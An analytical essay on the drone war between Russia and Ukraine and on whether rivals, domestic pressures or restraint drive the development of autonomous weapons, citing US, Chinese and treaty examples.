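Russia first responded to Ukrainian jammers with drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Ukrainian specialists had examined a captured one by March 2024. Russia used these drones widely after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region that August, and they helped cut the Ukrainians' supply road in early 2025. Ukraine then made large numbers of its own. Russia's V2U drone, which needs no pilot, appeared in February 2025. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same kind of small computer that Ukraine uses.

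Jammers don't stop drones that are guided by cable or need no signal. During 2025 both armies therefore hung nets over their supply roads, gave soldiers shotguns and sent up interceptor drones. These defences stop a drone physically, so they work however it is guided. Software that can find a truck may not be able to steer around a net, which gives drone designers a new problem.

Unilateral restraint played no visible part in any of this, since neither army had promised to forgo autonomous guidance. Ukraine added guidance to counter Russian jamming, and its modules were in use before Russia's autonomous V2U drone appeared. A treaty that barred Russia from building autonomous drones but let it keep its jammers would have left Ukraine with the same reason to automate.

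A restrained state could use cables to keep its pilots in control near the front. But a cable adds weight, can snag or break, and usually limits the drone to 10 or 20 kilometres, so the state would be at a disadvantage beyond that range.

The change was slower than Fedorov had expected. In January 2023 he had said there was great potential in the next six months, but almost three years later, by Scharre's account, pilots still steered most of the drones at the front. Both sides had strong wartime reasons to hurry, so the delay was probably because the technology was difficult rather than because of scruples.

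### Do rivals set the pace?

American officials have often said that China forces them to move quickly. When Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator drone programme, she said it would help to overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass", meaning more ships, more missiles and more people. That is good evidence that China's forces mattered to the programme. But she cited the size of those forces, not their autonomous weapons, so the United States would have had the same reason for Replicator even if China had renounced autonomous drones.

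Other pressures come from inside each country. Ukraine is short of soldiers and lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in April 2024, so it benefits from drones that need less of a pilot's time. The Georgetown researchers suggest that AI appeals to China's leaders partly because they distrust their own officers. According to Hiebert, Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption has removed more than half of the most senior officers since 2022. He adds that autonomous weapons have propaganda value. Chinese state television has shown armed robot dogs in combat drills and a computer rendering of an autonomous mothership that launches drones from space. Manufacturers also want sales, and Hiebert thinks the Pentagon's break with Anthropic encouraged start-ups to offer what Anthropic would not.

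It is hard to say how much each of these causes matters, partly because they are connected to the rivalry. Ukraine is short of soldiers and its drones face jamming because a larger country invaded it. China's distrust of its generals is closer to a purely domestic cause, but it explains why China would prefer machines to officers, not why it wants a stronger army.

Wars can also speed up military AI development in states that are not fighting. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine whether wars that do not pit great powers against each other make a great-power war more likely, including by serving as testing grounds. They point to the war in Ukraine, which has tied China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together through battlefield lessons, joint drone manufacturing and shared supplies of components. They judge it likely that such wars accelerate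 competition in military AI, and write that "arms race dynamics are already observable".

Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Every army can see from a war that small drones destroy tanks, and all of them may then buy drones without reacting to one another. The United States is planning a drone command after Ukraine and Russia both formed drone branches, but Ukraine is its partner, so it may be copying a success as much as answering a threat. Kempkey and colleagues also say their ratings concern only the direction of an effect, not its size. They add that the technologies demonstrated in the war arguably favour the defender, in which case their spread might not make a great-power war more likely.

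"Arms race" is a doubtful label for much of the military activity around autonomous weapons in 2026. Russia and Ukraine respond to each other within months, but they are at war, and armies at war have always copied and countered each other's weapons. The United States and China are closer to the usual meaning because they are at peace and both building up their forces. But each is responding to the other's armed forces as a whole, as well as to domestic pressures and lessons from Ukraine, and neither government publishes enough for outsiders to tell how much each factor matters.

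Comparing a handful of states cannot settle whether one state's restraint changes what its rivals do, either. The governments that favour a treaty are mostly smaller and safer than those that oppose it, and mostly lack a large arms industry. If their neighbours build few autonomous drones, a peaceful region may explain both the neighbours' behaviour and their own. A fair test would need two states facing the same kind of rival, only one of which held back. The war in Ukraine also changed how governments saw drones over the same few years, so it is risky to attribute a rival's actions to any one country's policy.

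Løvold thinks that states serious about limits will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as Canada and others did with landmines. A treaty made that way might eventually provide better evidence about the effects of restraint, because researchers could see whether members' rivals changed their plans after the members joined. They would learn most from a member with a hostile and well-armed neighbour. Pakistan and Japan are the most likely candidates, but each has shown that it does not want to be bound alone.
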